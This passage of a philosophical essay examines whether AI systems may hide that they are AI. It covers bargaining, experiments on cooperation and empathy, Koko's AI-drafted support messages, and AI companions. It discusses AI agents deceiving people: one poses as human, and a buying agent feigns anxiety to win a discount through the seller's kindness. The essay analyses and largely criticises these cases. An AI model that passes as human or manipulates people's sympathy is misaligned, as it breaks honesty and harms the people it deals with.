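Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, rejects any such exemption. He imagines Zach, a packaging-machine salesman who falsely tells a customer that other buyers are interested and that his boss forbids discounts. In fact, his boss would sell the machine for very little. Sherwood argues that if the two men had silently agreed that Zach may lie, saying so aloud should change nothing. But Zach would then have to add that all this "may or may not be true", and the customer would stop listening. The lie works only because the customer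 partly believes it. Sherwood also argues that expecting lies is not the same as agreeing to them, just as people who have to commute through a dangerous neighbourhood have not consented to being mugged.

In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) accepts that we have no reason to think bargainers consent to lies, but he doesn't think a bluff needs their consent. He imagines Paolo, a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. The others may still bluff, because Paolo has assumed the risk. On Strudler's account, a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. Lies about reservation prices are usually fair because each side can protect itself in the same way, but lies about the goods are not, because the buyer may not get what she thought she was buying. Lying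 about a reservation price to a naive bargainer may also be unfair, since he doesn't know the risk he is taking.

Strudler was once the naive bargainer when he asked a Madrid taxi driver to move about ten boxes. The driver said there were far too many, meaning only to start haggling. Strudler believed him, paid the metered fare and rented a car, and the driver left cursing. Strudler now thinks the lie was a reasonable way to convey that the job would be expensive. But both men lost a deal because of it, which gives some support to Dees and Cramton. In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (1991), they argued that the duty to be honest weakens when a bargainer has no grounds to trust the other side to follow the same rules. In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, their reply to Strudler, they added that such deception is regrettable even when justified, because the world would be better with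 less of it.

### Which side AI status falls on

The owner gets what she bargained for even if she never learns that the buyer used an AI, because that is not a fact about the van or the money. In that respect, his use of an AI is like his budget, and he may have a similar reason to hide it, since people tend to make somewhat lower offers to an AI than to a person.

The fact that a bargainer is an AI is less like a budget when the owner asks about it. A seller who hears "that's my final offer" allows for the chance that it isn't, but few people yet make the same allowance for "yes, I'm a person". A false statement about price can also convey something true, as the driver's complaint about the boxes did, whereas a false claim to be human conveys nothing true about the deal. So even someone who accepts Strudler's defence of bluffing has no reason to extend it to that lie. According to Sherwood,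 a professional rule exempts American lawyers' statements about price, value and acceptable settlements from the usual ban on falsehood. That list does not include statements about who or what is doing the bargaining.

Silence about being an AI is easier to defend, and will become more so as people learn to expect AI bargainers. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, mention several already in commercial use. Walmart's chatbots negotiate with suppliers, the clothing retailer ASOS has used a chatbot called Nibble to haggle with shoppers, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has one that bargains with buyers. Someone who trades on Xianyu every week may knowingly take the risk of haggling with an AI, but the restaurant owner, who was selling one old van over a messaging app, probably did not.

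The AI's anxious manner won the discount by appealing to the owner's kindness, and a human buyer who faked distress for that purpose would wrong her too. If she had taken it only as a sign that the buyer was near his limit, it would have been an ordinary bluff, much like the driver's feigned shock at the boxes. If the man really was worried about money, his AI could have truthfully told her so, and her kindness would have helped someone who needed it.

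Facts about the buyer can therefore matter more to the seller than whether the buyer's agent is an AI. She might gladly take two hundred pounds less from a worried student but not from a dealer who will resell the van. A human agent could hide the fact that the buyer is a dealer just as well as an AI could. People often buy through agents who don't say whom they act for, and a seller who wants only the best price has little reason to object. She has a claim to know more when the agent uses a false impression of the buyer's needs to win a concession.

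The owner also needs to know whether the AI can commit the man to a deal. If the AI agrees on a price but the man can still refuse it, she has shown what she will accept while he has committed to nothing, and he can come back and ask for another fifty pounds off. Car salesmen who have to "check with the manager" can do the same. Knowing that the agreement is binding would protect her whether an AI or a person made it, but she can't learn that just from being told she is dealing with an AI.

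### A bargaining game over 100 points

Fu and his co-authors tested whether people bargain differently with an AI when they know it is one. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka, mostly students, played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player proposes a division. If the second rejects it, she makes a counteroffer. If the first rejects that, he makes a final offer, and if she rejects that too, both get nothing. The researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, at 40 yen a point.

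Delay shrinks what the players receive. The first player's share is worth 0.6 of its face value at the second stage and 0.36 at the third, while the second player's is worth 0.4 and then 0.16. This puts the first player in a strong position, as working backwards shows. If both cared only about money, he could keep almost all 100 points at the last stage, which would be worth 36 to him. He would therefore accept 60 at the second stage, because 60 × 0.6 is also 36. That would leave his opponent 40, worth 16 to her after the discount. So he could open by offering her 16, and she would have no financial reason to refuse.

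Almost nobody opened that low, which suggests that players cared about fairness or expected others to. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of three versions. In the first, they bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points. In the third, a player was equally likely to be paid for her own points or for those an AI had earned against somebody else, so the points she left to the AI could end up as another participant's money.

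| | Human counterpart | AI, nobody else gains | AI, another person may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer made by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People accepting opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games settled at the first stage | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered the AI about three and a half points less than they offered one another, and equal splits were three times as common between humans as with an AI whose points went to nobody. Overall, people responded to low offers from that AI much as they did to low offers from a person, but they were much more willing to accept when another person might gain. They also reached agreement earlier when another person might gain than when the AI's points went to nobody. Timing did not differ significantly between human pairs and people dealing with an AI whose points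 went to nobody.

The AI's offers cannot explain the change in acceptance, because 253 of its 260 opening offers were exactly 40 points. A player who rejected 40 could not come out ahead, since even all 100 points at the second stage would be worth only 40 to her. Her own earnings cannot explain the change either, because in the third version her points had only an even chance of counting, so she lost less on average by rejecting an offer. The most likely explanation is that some players will give up money to punish an unfair offer, even from a machine, but not if a bystander may have to pay for it.

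The evidence is not conclusive. Each version had only 26 people, and the researchers did not tell players outright that someone else could receive the AI's points. Most players understood the payment rule, but many said it had little effect on their decisions. Some may have been lenient with the AI in the hope that others would do the same for the AI whose earnings they might receive. If concern for others explains the acceptances, it did not make people more generous when they opened the bargaining. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position outweighed that concern.

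If the result holds more widely, "I'm an AI" could mislead the restaurant owner unless the AI also says that it is acting for someone. She might think that refusing a fair price out of irritation would hurt nobody, when it would hurt a man who needs a van. The most useful disclosure would tell her both that she is haggling with an AI and who would benefit from the deal.

Knowing that a counterpart is an AI does not always make people bargain harder. In the last five rounds, players were more willing to accept low offers from the AI than from a person, even when its points went to nobody, and they reported less anger and disappointment. A seller who gets less angry at an AI might settle for less. Bahmani (2026), in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, told some negotiators that their opponent had used AI for training or assistance. This made no difference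 overall, though women tended to do worse after hearing it. Some people strongly prefer a human counterpart, however. Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which many people gave up money to bargain with a human instead of an AI.

### The cost to cooperation

In bargaining, one side's gain is mostly the other's loss, but when two sides can cooperate, hiding that one of them is an AI might help both. The standard way to study cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players each earn 5 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she earns 1 and the other earns 8. A player earns more by not cooperating, whatever her partner does, yet both earn less if neither cooperates than if both do. When the same two people play repeatedly, they can avoid this outcome by rewarding cooperation and punishing its absence.

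In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 online workers play at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half played with a person and half with S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent selfishness. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so they could separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believed their partner was.

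People who played with the algorithm cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 41% for those who played with a person, mainly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a machine, whether or not it was. This difference was negligible in the first round but clear by the second and third, even when the supposed human and the supposed machine had made the same moves. The algorithm made the problem worse because it lowered its expectations when people failed to cooperate, which made it less likely to seek a cooperative outcome. Disclosing that it was a machine eliminated its advantage over a human partner.

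The researchers also tried to correct the bias without deceiving anyone. They told another 190 players that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the machine like a human. These players behaved almost exactly like those who did not get this advice.

This gives a stronger reason for concealment than the loan calls did, where the lender gained the extra sales. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, with machines as well as with humans, so those who held back were probably hurting themselves and might have been better off not knowing they were playing with a machine.

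Later experiments suggest that many people cooperate less with AI partners for reasons other than mistrust. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments with this result. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports no difference when people played a prisoner's dilemma only once, but in repeated games people were more likely to exploit an AI, expecting it to cooperate while not cooperating themselves. This could explain why the advice to treat the machine like a human failed. Telling people that cooperation benefits them may not change their minds if they hope to take advantage of a cooperative machine.

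Exploiting an AI is harmless if nobody receives its winnings, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found the same behaviour when the AI was acting for a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports this too. In that study, 2,905 people played five games in which an early version of ChatGPT sometimes decided for a real participant. Players trusted a human partner 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62%. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% with a human to 49% with ChatGPT, although ChatGPT always cooperated. When dividing ten units of money, people offered an average of 4.81 to a human and 4.53 when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept.

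In each case, a person bore the loss, and these players knew it, whereas the players in Osaka had to work it out. Concern for the person behind an AI therefore seems weaker than the Osaka acceptances suggest, or at least seems to depend on what people are deciding. Players in these versions chose for a human partner and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference in how they treated the two.

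Other experiments found little or no penalty. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was human or AI. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let 126 people chat with GPT-5.2 during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation with it was high. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents in an experiment with 1,152 people. Only the fair agents, which occasionally broke a promise, as people do, drew as much cooperation as humans. A company may therefore be able to increase cooperation by changing how its AI behaves, and should try that before hiding that it is an AI.

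### Agreeing in advance not to be told

If people benefit from not knowing that they are dealing with an AI, perhaps they could agree not to be told. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that only the people who deal with machines may make this choice, because making it for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But an AI cannot ask someone's permission to pass as human, since asking would reveal that it is an AI. People would therefore have to agree beforehand to a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances.

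Strudler discusses a Kantian argument that such an agreement is impossible, because valid consent requires understanding what one consents to. To consent to a lie about the weather, I would have to know the truth, and then the lie could not deceive me. Strudler replies that I can agree to let someone tell me one lie in the next five minutes without knowing which statement it will be. People do something similar in the parlour game Liar, Liar, where the rules require them to deceive one another. In the same way, a seller could agree that some buyers on a website will be AIs and that nobody will tell her which.

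The harder problem is getting agreement from everyone the policy affects. Sherwood points out that only the holder of a right can give it up. If nine in ten users vote for the policy, the tenth still hasn't agreed to it. A website could solve this by asking each user and identifying its AIs to anyone who declines. A caller who phones a restaurant has no record of whether the person answering has agreed.

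The choice must also be real. Sherwood accepts that tourists who haggle in a bazaar may have consented to being lied to, but he calls this "consent or go without" and doesn't apply this reasoning to food, shelter or a job that requires someone to negotiate. If every second-hand marketplace put the policy in its terms of use, a woman who had to sell her van would have little choice but to accept.

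A user who accepts the policy agrees only to what it covers. Strudler gives the example of someone who accepts a lift from a man who sometimes drives drunk. If he turns out to be drunk and crashes, she can still complain. Similarly, a seller who agrees not to be told which buyers are AIs has not agreed to let the AIs pretend that a rich client is poor, or claim to be human if she asks. If she does ask, she has probably changed her mind about wanting to know, and an honest answer would respect that.

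Dvorak and colleagues tested an arrangement much like an announced policy, although that was not their purpose. In some versions of their games, players knew that the other person could hand a decision to ChatGPT but not whether they had. Players in these versions scored 0.71 on a combined measure of how far people's choices helped the players earn money, compared with 0.69 when they knew they faced a human and 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT. The possibility of facing an AI did not measurably lower the score, even though players expected others to use it often.

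This matters because these players didn't have to believe anything false. A website could announce that any buyer may be a person or an AI, and might keep the cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues thought required deception. However, the evidence comes from single decisions without conversation or feedback, and people may behave differently once they have met many AIs. The players may also have put the possibility out of their minds, as chatbot users forget the notices they read. And such a notice is only informative if it reflects the real odds. If almost every buyer were an AI, saying that some might be would mislead people. Secrecy also slightly increased the use of AI, with people handing over 41% of decisions when their partners couldn't tell and 38% when they could.

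### The comparison with blind auditions

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare their proposal with the screens that major orchestras began to use in auditions so that the jury could not see who the candidates were and, above all, whether they were women. The researchers say this reduced discrimination and also helps orchestras hire better players. People may likewise accept not knowing whether they are dealing with a machine if that improves cooperation.

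The researchers point out a limit to the comparison. A screen makes an audition fairer and more efficient, while hiding the fact that someone is dealing with a machine may increase efficiency but reduce respect and dignity. The screen protects musicians from losing work over something that has no bearing on how they play. A current AI, like the sales chatbot, has no such interest to protect, so nobody owes it fairness.

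But its principal may have one. Suppose a man haggles through an AI because he stammers, and sellers give him worse terms once they know they are dealing with an AI. He loses money for a reason unrelated to what he is buying, much as the musician does. Dvorak's results suggest that this could happen even if sellers knew a person was behind the AI. This is a serious argument for concealment, but it applies much less to a large company that uses AI to save on wages, because the company can send a person instead if the AI gets slightly worse offers.

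Jurors also know that there is a screen and what it hides, and they do not form a false belief about the person behind it. The people whom Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues misinformed were more like jurors introduced to the wrong musician. Dvorak's players, who knew that their partner's decision might come from ChatGPT, were much closer to the jury's position.

A screen also works because the jury can still hear everything it should judge. Many simple bargains are similar, because the seller needs only the price, the terms and an assurance that the buyer is bound by them. The van was different because the screen hid whether there was anyone to feel sorry for. No orchestra would let a candidate call out from behind the screen that she needs the job to support a sick child. A marketplace that hid which buyers were AIs would need a similar rule that let buyers name any price but not ask for sympathy.

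## Emotional support written by an AI

Sympathy may lead a seller to lower her price, but people who write to a support service come for the sympathy itself, so it matters more to them whether a person is there to feel it. The best-known dispute about this concerns Koko, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its users describe their troubles online and receive short replies from other users, who are anonymous volunteers. In October 2022, Koko let volunteers send replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

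### What Koko's users knew

Volunteers could edit, send or reject each draft. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the trial on Twitter in January 2023 and said it covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. He said recipients rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than those volunteers wrote alone, and response times halved, to "well under a minute". Koko still ended the trial after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", Morris told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*).

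Morris had also tweeted that once people learned a machine had helped to write the messages, "it didn't work". The tweet caused an uproar because it sounded as if Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress and told them afterwards. Morris replied that by "people" he meant himself and his team. If so, the only people known to have stopped liking the messages are those who ran the service, and we can't learn from the trial how users felt when they found out.

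Accounts differ on what users knew. Morris said that Koko explained the AI's role when people signed up, but Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* cites a New Scientist report that users did not seem to have received any such alert. Each message carried the line "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", but according to an NBC News report reposted in oharakecil's *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), recipients saw no further details.

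That line was true but vague. It could describe a bot that corrected a volunteer's spelling or one that wrote the whole message while the volunteer only pressed a button. Koko had promised "real people who truly get you", as Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) pointed out, so a user would have assumed that the volunteer wrote most of the message. Morris also said that the feature was opt-in, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. But as Graber-Stiehl (2023) describes it in a feature for *Nature*, the choice belonged to the person writing the reply, so opting in did not mean that the recipient had consented.

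Critics also objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without an ethics review. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone trying unproven technology on such people should "overly disclose" what they are doing. This complaint is separate from the one about AI, since it would also apply if Koko had secretly compared two styles of human-written reply. Its users would still have been unwitting research subjects, but they would have been right to think that a person had written to them.

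The high ratings are hard to interpret. Users may have understood the label and liked replies they knew an AI had helped write, or some may have missed or misread it and thought they were rating a stranger's own words.

### The same reply under two labels

A source-label experiment avoids this problem by showing people the same words and varying only the stated source, human or AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was, but an AI wrote all the replies.

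People found AI-written replies more empathic when they believed a person had written them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, quotes an effect size of 0.34 for the original study, meaning that the two groups' average ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would rate the replies higher than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect on a measure of shared warmth, uplift and trust was 0.43. Zhao, a Stanford student, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found effects of 0.47 on empathy and 0.37 on the second measure.

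The label made a moderate difference, and people rated the replies positively under both labels. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care* reports that the label made almost no difference when researchers had the AI concentrate on showing that it understood the person's feelings. The label mattered more when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern.

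Some participants believed that a person had replied but suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI. The more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. The suspicion may not have caused the low ratings, since people may suspect AI because they find a reply bland. Zhao found no significant effect of suspicion, though her sample was probably too small to detect a modest one.

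Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait because they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, reports that some were willing to wait up to two years. That is easy to say, so the exact figure probably means less than the finding that some people were just as willing to wait for a human who would only read about their experience and not reply.

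*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment that varied both who wrote a reply and who participants thought had written it. Participants felt more heard by messages the AI had written than by messages people had written, but less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. As *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes, participants who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by the AI and by the human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 492 participants in online conversations designed to make strangers feel close. The AI created more closeness than humans did, but only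 when the researchers had labelled it as human.

### When people know and still prefer the AI's reply

Other recent results suggest that the label matters less. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would comfort them and were always told truthfully who had replied. Participants chose the human in 57 to 62% of cases, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

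In the most realistic of the four studies, 148 people described events from their own lives and later received replies from the sources they had chosen. The AI's replies still scored higher, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This doesn't contradict Rubin and colleagues, because here the replies differed in wording as well as source, and the AI may have written better ones than the strangers it was compared with. The gap also shrank considerably when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people the researchers had picked for their skill.

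*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that an AI label had no significant effect on how 641 people rated advice about a possible break-up. Ratings were slightly lower under the AI label, but the difference could have been chance. However, the participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. If the label works by taking away a person's sense that someone cares about them, it would have little effect on people the advice wasn't meant for.

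### What the label takes away

People may rate an AI's reply lower because they learn from the label that something they value is missing, or because they are prejudiced against help that is just as good. A source-label experiment comes close to running the trust test, because the words are the same under both labels, but it can only show whether people feel that something is missing. People who believed that a person had replied felt better, although an AI had written the reply.

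Some of the drop in ratings may come from people's beliefs about software rather than from lost comfort or prejudice. Someone who believes that software can't feel anything will give it a low score for sharing her feelings because she thinks that is the correct answer. But Rubin's participants also reported fewer positive emotions and more negative ones when they thought an AI had replied, so they did lose some comfort.

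Ratings hardly fell for replies that only showed understanding, whereas a general dislike of AI should have lowered them for every kind of reply. This suggests that people were reacting to the absence of a person who felt something. Prejudice against the AI's help is an even weaker explanation for why some people wanted a human to read their story and say nothing, since that human offered no help in the usual sense. Still, the preference for human comfort may partly reflect a wider aversion to AI. Wenger and colleagues point out that people are also averse to AI advice on societal issues and moral dilemmas.

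The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the nine studies, has proposed an explanation of what is missing from an AI's empathy. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she argues that we use empathy to judge how close we are to someone and whether we can expect their support in future. It is a much weaker signal if it takes little effort or if someone has outsourced it. In the abstract of a talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), she adds that effort makes the signal credible, and reports experiments in which people felt more empathy, trust and support the more effort they thought a human had made.

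The evidence on effort is awkward for her. In all four of Wenger's studies, people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Perhaps they were rating how much work the text seemed to have taken, since an AI's long, careful paragraph looks like more work than a stranger's two sentences. But a friend who writes two clumsy sentences at midnight has given up sleep to do it when she could have waited until morning, while the AI has given up nothing. On the trust account, it matters that the other person's trouble moved her, and her effort is only evidence of that.

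Perry's point about the future fits friends and relatives better than it fits Koko. An anonymous volunteer will probably never write to the same person again, so his kindness is almost no evidence of whom that person can count on next year. The people in Rubin's studies also thought they were hearing from strangers, and the label still mattered to them. They may have been applying to strangers a habit that makes sense among friends, in which case even a human stranger would not have given them part of what they missed. Strawson's view of good will explains their reaction without treating it as a mistake. Someone whom a stranger takes the trouble to comfort has reason to value his attitude for its own sake, even if she never hears from him again.

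This supports the restaurant owner's complaint about the reply to her post, but not everyone would necessarily feel as she does. In two of Wenger's studies, about a quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time.

### Comfort that rests on a false belief

For a week, the owner was less unhappy than she would otherwise have been. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare. Someone who judges comfort only by how it feels might say that she benefited, and that the harm came from telling her that an AI wrote the support.

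Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares comfort from an AI to a placebo, an inactive treatment that helps because the patient expects it to. He argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. The newsletter Mindful AI explains that the relief a patient gets from a placebo is real but doesn't entitle a doctor to lie to produce it.

The comparison usefully separates the comfort from the means of producing it, but it makes the false belief seem more necessary than it is. People can still get much of the comfort when they know they are talking to an AI. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man who talked to ChatGPT about his father's death says he opened up more because he didn't feel he was "being a burden", although it felt as if no real human was behind the messages. A 47-year-old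 felt "cared for and listened to" while knowing that he wasn't talking to a person. In Yin's experiment, people felt as heard by an openly labelled AI as by an openly labelled human. A service that hides its AI can therefore claim credit only for the extra comfort that the false belief adds, which is moderate on average.

But the person may find out, as the owner did, and then lose the comfort and feel foolish for having been grateful. While she still believes the stranger is real, she may act on that belief, for example by not ringing her sister because she thinks she has already talked to somebody.

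An AI that comforts one user while posing as a volunteer can also make human volunteers' messages less helpful to others. If users learn that some of a service's volunteers are really AIs, they will start to doubt the rest, and on Rubin's evidence, a doubtful reader may get less from a message that a person wrote. Perry similarly said in Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes them all.

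Concealment is easiest to defend when someone in despair at three in the morning would close the app if she knew no human was there. The false belief may help her far more than it helps the average participant in an experiment, and losing the one thing supporting her mood could be dangerous. But whether a human is there also matters most to her. If she writes that she has taken pills, she may believe that somebody now knows and will send help. A service that lets her believe this leaves her less safe than if she had rung a friend. It could tell her that an AI is answering and offer to connect her to a person. If no person is available, she needs to know that too.

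### When a person sends what an AI wrote

Like Koko's volunteers, people now use AI to write difficult messages. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) compares two cases. In the first, a man has an AI tidy up his meeting notes and says nothing when a colleague praises their clarity. In the second, a dead woman's best friend gives a heartfelt eulogy at the funeral, and the woman's adult child later discovers that an AI wrote all of it.

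The friend may well have loved the dead woman, but Sahebi and Montefiore hold that the speech still deceived the mourner, who wrongly took it to be the product of the friend's own thoughts and feelings. They argue that when we present something as ours, we imply both that we agree with it and that we wrote it. The meeting notes create the same kind of false belief, but it is trivial there, as using a spell-checker is outside a spelling bee.

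Even so, the mourner is dealing with a person. The friend stood there, remembered the dead woman, and could answer questions about her afterwards. Koko's case is less clear, and counting how many words the AI wrote would not settle it. A volunteer who reads a long post twice and sends the AI's draft unchanged, because it says exactly what he wants to say, has responded to the person who wrote the post. If he changes three words of the draft without having read the post, he has only passed on an AI's response, and the person who receives it is dealing with an AI in every way that matters to her. Replies that arrived in well under a minute make it doubtful that every volunteer read carefully.

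A volunteer who reads an AI's draft and agrees with it can send "I'm so sorry" sincerely, but agreeing with a false statement doesn't make it true. According to Graber-Stiehl, Koko's bot was already suggesting openings such as "I've been there" before the trial. A volunteer should send those words about a divorce only if the volunteer has been divorced.

Whether a human sender must mention the AI depends on what the reader will infer from the words. Nobody thinks the sender of a greeting card wrote the printed verse, so it misleads no one. But suppose a man writes to his sister after their mother dies, when the two haven't spoken for ten years. She will search each phrase for signs of whether he wants to be her brother again, which is the kind of inference Perry describes. If he asked an AI for "a warm condolence letter" and copied out the result, she will learn almost nothing about him while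 thinking she has learned a great deal, so he owes her the truth. If he spent an evening telling the AI what he regretted and kept only the sentences he meant, she will be roughly right about how he feels, though he might still do well to mention the AI.

Sahebi and Montefiore think that if the friend at the funeral was too overcome by grief to write anything, staying silent about the AI could be permissible, though still objectionable. But grief explains why she needed help, not why she hid it. She could have said that she had needed help to find the words but meant every one of them. If that seemed wrong in front of the mourners, she could have told the family a week later. A later explanation would have served almost as well because the mourners had nothing to decide at the funeral, whereas a borrower who learns the truth only after taking out a loan has lost the chance to refuse it.

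Disclosure can harm a human sender's reputation, which is not a concern for a chatbot. Sahebi and Montefiore note that people regard those who write with AI as less competent and less authentic. A man who writes poorly in his second language may feel as much for a bereaved friend as anyone, but if he has to disclose the AI every time, the friend may doubt that he does. AI can also help supporters write more empathic messages. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received suggestions for improving their messages, and readers often rated the results as more empathic than what people wrote alone. It would be unfair to require disclosure from everyone who accepts such a suggestion. The duty should apply when the help would mislead the reader about what the sender did or feels.

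A service like Koko has less excuse than a grieving friend for staying silent about an AI's role, because it designs the tool, writes the label and promises its users real people. Koko could have replaced "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" with "A volunteer read your message and chose this reply, which an AI drafted." To say that honestly, it would have had to make sure the volunteer had read the message.

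## AI companions whose users already know

People who wrote to Koko hoped for a few kind words from a stranger. People who join a dating site hope for much more from whoever replies, and the site can make money from that hope. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes how the dating company Match Group sent people teasers such as "someone likes you" to draw them back or sell them a subscription. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts Match Group's deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures. An AI could take the deception much further by writing as the admirer for months, though the Match Group case did not involve an AI posing as an admirer.

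Suppose a man subscribes after such a notice, and the woman who likes him is an AI that the site runs. He writes to her every night for two months and sends her intimate photographs. On Dougherty's view, he did not validly agree to any of this if he would have refused an AI, and he almost certainly would have, since he joined to meet someone. The view Manson defends implies the same, because her being an AI is a strong deal-breaker. So does Bromwich and Millum's view, because a dating site knows why people join.

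Paid intimate chat is a less clear case. A man who pays by the message for erotic conversation probably expects a false name and feigned desire, and he might have accepted an AI at a lower price. An AI may therefore be only a weak deal-breaker for him. But he may also be paying for a real person's attention, even if it is insincere. If the company hides its AI because it expects him to stop paying, it has reason to think he would refuse if he knew.

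Users of companion apps know when they sign up that the companion is an AI. One such app, Replika, has the slogan "The AI companion who cares", quoted in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Users can learn from this slogan that Replika is an AI without knowing whether the claim that it cares is true.

### Being told, believing and feeling

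A user who has been told that her companion is an AI may not keep this in mind, and even if she does, she may not feel or act accordingly. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) and the same researchers' paper on break-ups draw on interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One man said that when he was depressed, "I start thinking that he's a real person". Another said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists." One night, as he cycled home in tears, he thought he heard something, wondered whether she had come into the real world to find him, and stopped to look around.

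A reminder might have helped the first man, who lost sight of a fact he knew. The second man would have learned nothing new from one, since most of the time he had the right belief and a feeling that didn't match it.

Such feelings do not show that someone is confused. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments from 1994 in which people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were not dealing with humans. A user in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) knows that a companion's words are "just the algorithm at work" but still cries at them, as people cry at films. Someone's actions may reveal more about her beliefs than her feelings do. If she turns down a job abroad because her companion would be lonely, she is treating it as something that can be lonely, whatever she would say if asked.

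A user may also know that her companion is an AI but be wrong about what an AI can do. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports a survey of 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. Of the Replika users, 27.7% believed that AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. Companion apps may encourage this belief, but people who already hold it may also be more likely to choose these apps.

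*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that users who misunderstand how companions work can wrongly infer that a companion has changed through knowing them and come to care about them. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that her companion cared about her because he brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. An "AI" label won't correct this mistake, because she never took him for a human.

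### Whether it is make-believe

Many users may be knowingly playing make-believe. The philosopher Tom Roberts argues that people treat chatbots as fictional characters, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. On his account, users confide in the character and grow fond of it while knowing that little is at stake morally, which would explain why they have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. Roberts did not survey users to test this.

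In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argued that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have a meaning within the user's make-believe. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) added that users imagine what the chatbot does while they are away.

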